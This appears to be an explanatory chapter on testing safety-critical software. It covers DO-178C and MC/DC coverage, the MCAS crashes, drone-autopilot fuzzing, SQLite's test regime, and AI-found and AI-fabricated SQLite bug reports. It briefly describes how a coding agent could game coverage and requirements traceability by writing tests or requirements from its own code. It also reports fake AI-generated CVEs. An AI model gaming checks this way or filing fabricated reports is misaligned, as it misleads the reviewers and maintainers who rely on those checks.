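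The oracle has a similar problem. A flight control system handles at least ten inputs a second, so it would produce more than 100 trillion outputs in 3 billion hours. Only another program could check them all, and it might overlook some types of failure. Butler and Finelli also warn that checking often makes a test slower than real operation.

Systems that rarely have to act are much easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that a single computer would need 16 days to reach their target if the system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. With one input an hour, it would need 31.7 years, which 1,000 computers could cut to less than 12 days. An emergency shutdown system might act rarely enough for this kind of testing, but a flight control system would not.

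### What DO-178C asks for

Littlewood and Strigini note that the billion-hour target formally excludes software faults. For software, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept the DO-178C standard, published in 2011. Under it, developers must show how they specified, wrote and checked a program, but they don't have to demonstrate a failure rate. The standard gives no guidance on methods for predicting reliability from data such as how often bugs turn up. According to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, such methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

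Littlewood and Strigini criticized the previous edition, DO-178B. They said the standard required a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove that software achieved it, settled for an insufficient method. Some readers called this a caricature. Others used the same arithmetic to defend the standard, arguing that regulators shouldn't demand a proof that nobody can supply. Littlewood and Strigini later answered that good practices are evidence that a program may have no bugs at all. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't establish any particular failure rate for a program that does have bugs.

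DO-178C is strictest at Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Developers must write detailed requirements and link every piece of code to them. They must base their tests on the requirements and include *robustness tests*, which check how the program handles abnormal inputs and conditions. Fuzzing could contribute to these, but each test still needs an expected result. The source code must also be reviewed or analyzed to confirm that it meets the requirements and follows the project's coding rules.

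The developers then measure how much of the code their requirements-based tests exercised. A gap may mean that a test is missing, that nobody wrote down a requirement, or that the code has no purpose. An agent that reads the code and writes tests to fill the gaps could reach 100% coverage without finding out which of these caused each gap.

### Four tests for three conditions

The coverage measure for Level A is *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC. It requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Take this simplified rule for pushing an aircraft's nose down when its angle to the oncoming air is dangerously high:

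```
if (angle_high && flaps_up && autopilot_off)
    trim_nose_down();
```

The symbol `&&` means "and". These four tests give full MC/DC:

| Test | Angle high | Flaps up | Autopilot off | Pushes nose down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no |

Tests 2, 3 and 4 each differ from test 1 in one condition and produce a different outcome from it. Branch coverage, a weaker measure, needs only tests 1 and 2, which together take the program down both branches. If the programmer had forgotten to check the flaps, those two tests would still pass, but test 3 would fail.

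MC/DC is popular partly because it needs few tests. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests can be enough. However, so few tests can miss a wrong threshold. If the program counted an angle as high at 5 degrees when the requirement said 15, tests at 0 and 30 degrees would still pass and give full MC/DC. Tests just above and below 15 would catch this mistake, but not a mistake in the requirement itself.

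### The requirement behind two crashes

The rule above resembles the one for MCAS, software that Boeing added to the 737 MAX to make it handle more like earlier 737s. People wrote MCAS, and its main fault was in what they designed it to do.

MCAS used one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor in use read far above the true angle. Because the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS responded by pushing the nose down. After the pilots corrected this, it could do so again a few seconds later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

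MCAS had responded to the false reading as its designers intended. A test based on that requirement would supply a high angle-of-attack reading and pass when the nose went down. Full MC/DC coverage would not change that result, because test 1 requires exactly this behavior.

A more general property could have exposed the danger. Under aviation's safety rules, no single fault should cause a catastrophe. A generator could make one sensor fail at a time in a flight simulator, and the test could check that the aircraft stayed under control.

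Even this test would need a realistic simulated pilot. Boeing had rated unwanted MCAS activation as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognize the problem and respond within seconds. A simulated pilot programmed to respond that way would have saved the aircraft, and the test would have passed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had triggered the unwanted movement without simulating the underlying sensor fault, so the pilots didn't face the other alarms that such a fault sets off. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares readings from both sensors and pushes the nose down only once for each high-angle event.

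Researchers have used properties and simulated flights to test the open-source autopilots that fly many drones. *PGFuzz* (2021) describes a fuzzer that checked 56 rules on three of them, ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi. It varied commands, settings and conditions such as wind, and kept changes that brought the drone closer to breaking a rule. If a drone must stay below 100 meters, for example, a flight that reaches 95 meters is a better starting point than one that reaches 20. Code coverage can't be used to tell these flights apart if both run the same code.

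The fuzzer found 156 previously unknown bugs, and the developers acknowledged 106. These results come from autopilot code written before coding agents existed, by developers who didn't have to meet the standards for airliners.

### Where unread code would conflict

DO-178C doesn't prohibit AI-written code. A manufacturer could have an agent write a function, then put that function through every review and test that a human-written one would need. A process in which nobody reads the code, like StrongDM's software factory, conflicts with the standard.

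Tools can do some of the checking, but if a tool replaces a required step and nobody verifies its output, the manufacturer must first *qualify* it by producing evidence that it can be trusted with that step. An AI reviewer would be difficult to qualify because it may give different results for the same code. A proof checker is more promising, and a supplement to DO-178C allows formal proofs to replace some reviews and tests. People would still have to establish that the proofs were about the right requirements.

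An agent could also undermine the links between requirements and code without formally breaking any rule. If it writes the code first and derives the detailed requirements from it, every line will have a matching requirement, even the lines that are wrong. Property tests based only on the code have the same weakness.

The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap and the AI guidance that EASA proposed in November 2025 mainly cover machine learning that operates in aircraft and other aviation systems. Ordinary code that an AI wrote during development still has to meet the same DO-178C objectives as any other code.

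### SQLite's two kinds of testing

The database engine SQLite, which people wrote and which runs in many phones, browsers and other products, is tested with both full MC/DC and constant fuzzing. According to Voss, in *Six Bugs That Never Existed*, its developers have maintained full MC/DC since August 2009. Full MC/DC is only one of DO-178C's requirements, so it doesn't make SQLite certified flight software.

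By its own account, SQLite has about 156,000 lines of code and 92 million lines of tests, or 590 times as much. The suite that provides full MC/DC has about 50,000 test cases, which expand to 2.4 million when run with different settings. Before a release, the developers run about 248 million tests. Another suite sends 7.2 million queries to SQLite and four other database systems and compares the answers.

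SQLite's own fuzzer, dbsqlfuzz, changes a database file and the commands that run on it at the same time. The account gives two figures for the number of cases it tries each day, a billion and 500 million. The second fits the stated equipment, since 16 processor cores each running 400 cases a second would get through about 550 million a day. At that rate, the fuzzer runs 3 billion cases in less than six days, but these are no evidence of how the software would behave over 3 billion hours of use, because each case lasts a few thousandths of a second and the fuzzer chooses inputs to cause trouble, not to resemble those that applications send.

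The developers find that MC/DC conflicts with fuzzing over *defensive code*, which careful programmers add to handle situations that should be impossible. If a situation really is impossible, no test can reach the code that handles it, so the program can't achieve full MC/DC unless the programmer removes that code. But if the programmer removes it and was wrong about what is impossible, a fuzzer may find an input that causes the situation, and the program will have no protection against it. In the developers' experience, MC/DC helps make code reliable in normal use, and fuzzing helps make it resist attack.

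As a compromise, the developers label each defensive check "always true" or "never true". During most tests, the program stops if a label is wrong. When the developers measure coverage, they replace the labelled checks with fixed values, so these no longer count as conditions to test. The checks work normally in the released product, so the protection remains, but the 100% coverage figure leaves them out.

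The developers also plant bugs by altering the program's branch instructions one at a time. The tests miss some of these bugs because they don't affect the program's results. For example, one makes a lookup function return 0 for every name, which slows the search but never changes the answer. The developers have to mark such cases by hand.

Most of SQLite's testing time now goes to fuzzing. Its developers say full MC/DC still lets them fix the bugs that fuzzers find with little risk of breaking something else. They doubt that full MC/DC would be worth the effort for a typical application.

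### What AI found in SQLite

In October 2024 an AI agent called Big Sleep found a memory error in SQLite that the project's tests and fuzzers had missed. The agent, running Gemini 1.5 Pro, received a recent change to SQLite and looked for related mistakes. It found the error in a function that handles searches of `generate_series`, a feature that produces lists of numbers (Google Project Zero, 2024).

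SQLite normally numbers columns from 0, but it uses −1 for the row's built-in ID. The function subtracted 1 from the column number and used the result as a position in a list. A search by row ID therefore gave position −2, and the function wrote to memory in front of the list. One short command was enough to trigger it:

```
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

An assertion in the code would have stopped the program at this point. But SQLite's developers turn off its 6,754 assertions in the released product because they make SQLite about three times slower, whereas TigerBeetle leaves its assertions on. SQLite's developers fixed the bug the day they received the report, before it reached an official release.

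The fuzzers had missed the bug mainly because of their harnesses. The OSS-Fuzz harness didn't include `generate_series`, and another contained an older version of the function without the bug. Google's team then fuzzed the version with the bug for 150 processor-hours, starting from samples that contained both necessary keywords, and still didn't find it. Coverage gave the fuzzer little guidance, and most of its random changes produced commands that SQLite rejected.

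The bug was in `generate_series`, an optional extension, while SQLite's coverage figure applies to the core. Voss treats the discovery as proof that a bug had survived full MC/DC, but it is better evidence of a gap in what the developers measured. Google's team said at the time that a fuzzer built for SQLite would probably have been at least as effective as the agent.

A second bug is a better test of MC/DC, because it was in the core. SecurityWeek reports that Big Sleep found it in 2025, when, according to Google, only attackers knew about it. It involved queries that combine values from many rows, such as sums. SQLite stored the position of each column used in such a query as a 16-bit number, which can't exceed 32,767. A query with more columns than that made the number overflow, and the program could then read past the end of an array, according to SQLite's list of vulnerabilities. MC/DC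 measures whether tests exercise the conditions a program has, so it can't reveal that a check on the size of the query is missing.

In 2026 AI tools began to find many problems. SQLite (2026) describes its July release as fixes for problems "mostly coming from AIs". By August, according to Voss, the reports were slowing down and becoming less significant. This decline is consistent with the tools having found most of the problems they could, but it doesn't show how many remain.

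Many other reports were worthless. In May, the project had to open a separate forum because of what SQLite's *About This Forum* calls an "avalanche" of AI-generated reports. In July, security analysts began asking about nonexistent vulnerabilities that already had entries in the public CVE database. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, SQLite's creator, Hipp (2026), reports "many dozen" such entries and no valid ones in a random sample. He confirmed in August that the fake entries had been taken down.

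According to Willison, SQLite's developers now accept bug reports from agents if the reports include a test that reproduces the problem. They don't accept code written by agents.

### A bug that survived for 16 years

Failures at a customer exposed the most serious of these bugs, without the use of fuzzers or AI. Tailscale's *How we tracked down a 16-year-old SQLite bug* (2026) reports that the networking company's databases became corrupted 19 times in six months.

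SQLite can save new data to a temporary log and copy it into the main database later. If another write arrived at the wrong moment during the copying, SQLite could treat data as already copied when it wasn't, and that data would be lost. Tailscale controlled the copying itself and did it unusually often, which made this timing more likely.

The bug dates from 2010, after SQLite had reached full MC/DC. Tests can show that every condition affects the outcome without making two operations overlap with the timing that triggers a bug. The developers found this one with an execution trace, by recording every change to the database files on Tailscale's live system until the corruption happened again. Even after they understood the bug, they had to add special code to trigger it in their tests.

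Deterministic simulation might have found it sooner. An Antithesis employee had Claude write a simple test that saved and copied data at the same time, and the company's simulator exposed the bug in 15 minutes. The repaired version passed the same test. This was a vendor's demonstration on a known bug, and the employee had told Claude which part of SQLite to test. But the checks were ordinary, such as whether the database had lost any saved data, and a tester could have written them without knowing about the bug.

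Tailscale's experience also shows why a period without failures proves little. Six weeks passed between two of the 19 failures. If failures had occurred independently and at a constant rate, as Littlewood and Strigini's formula assumes, any given six weeks would have had only about a 1% chance of passing without one. Tailscale therefore added a warning for the dangerous collision and confirmed the repair only when, two months later, the warning appeared and the database survived.
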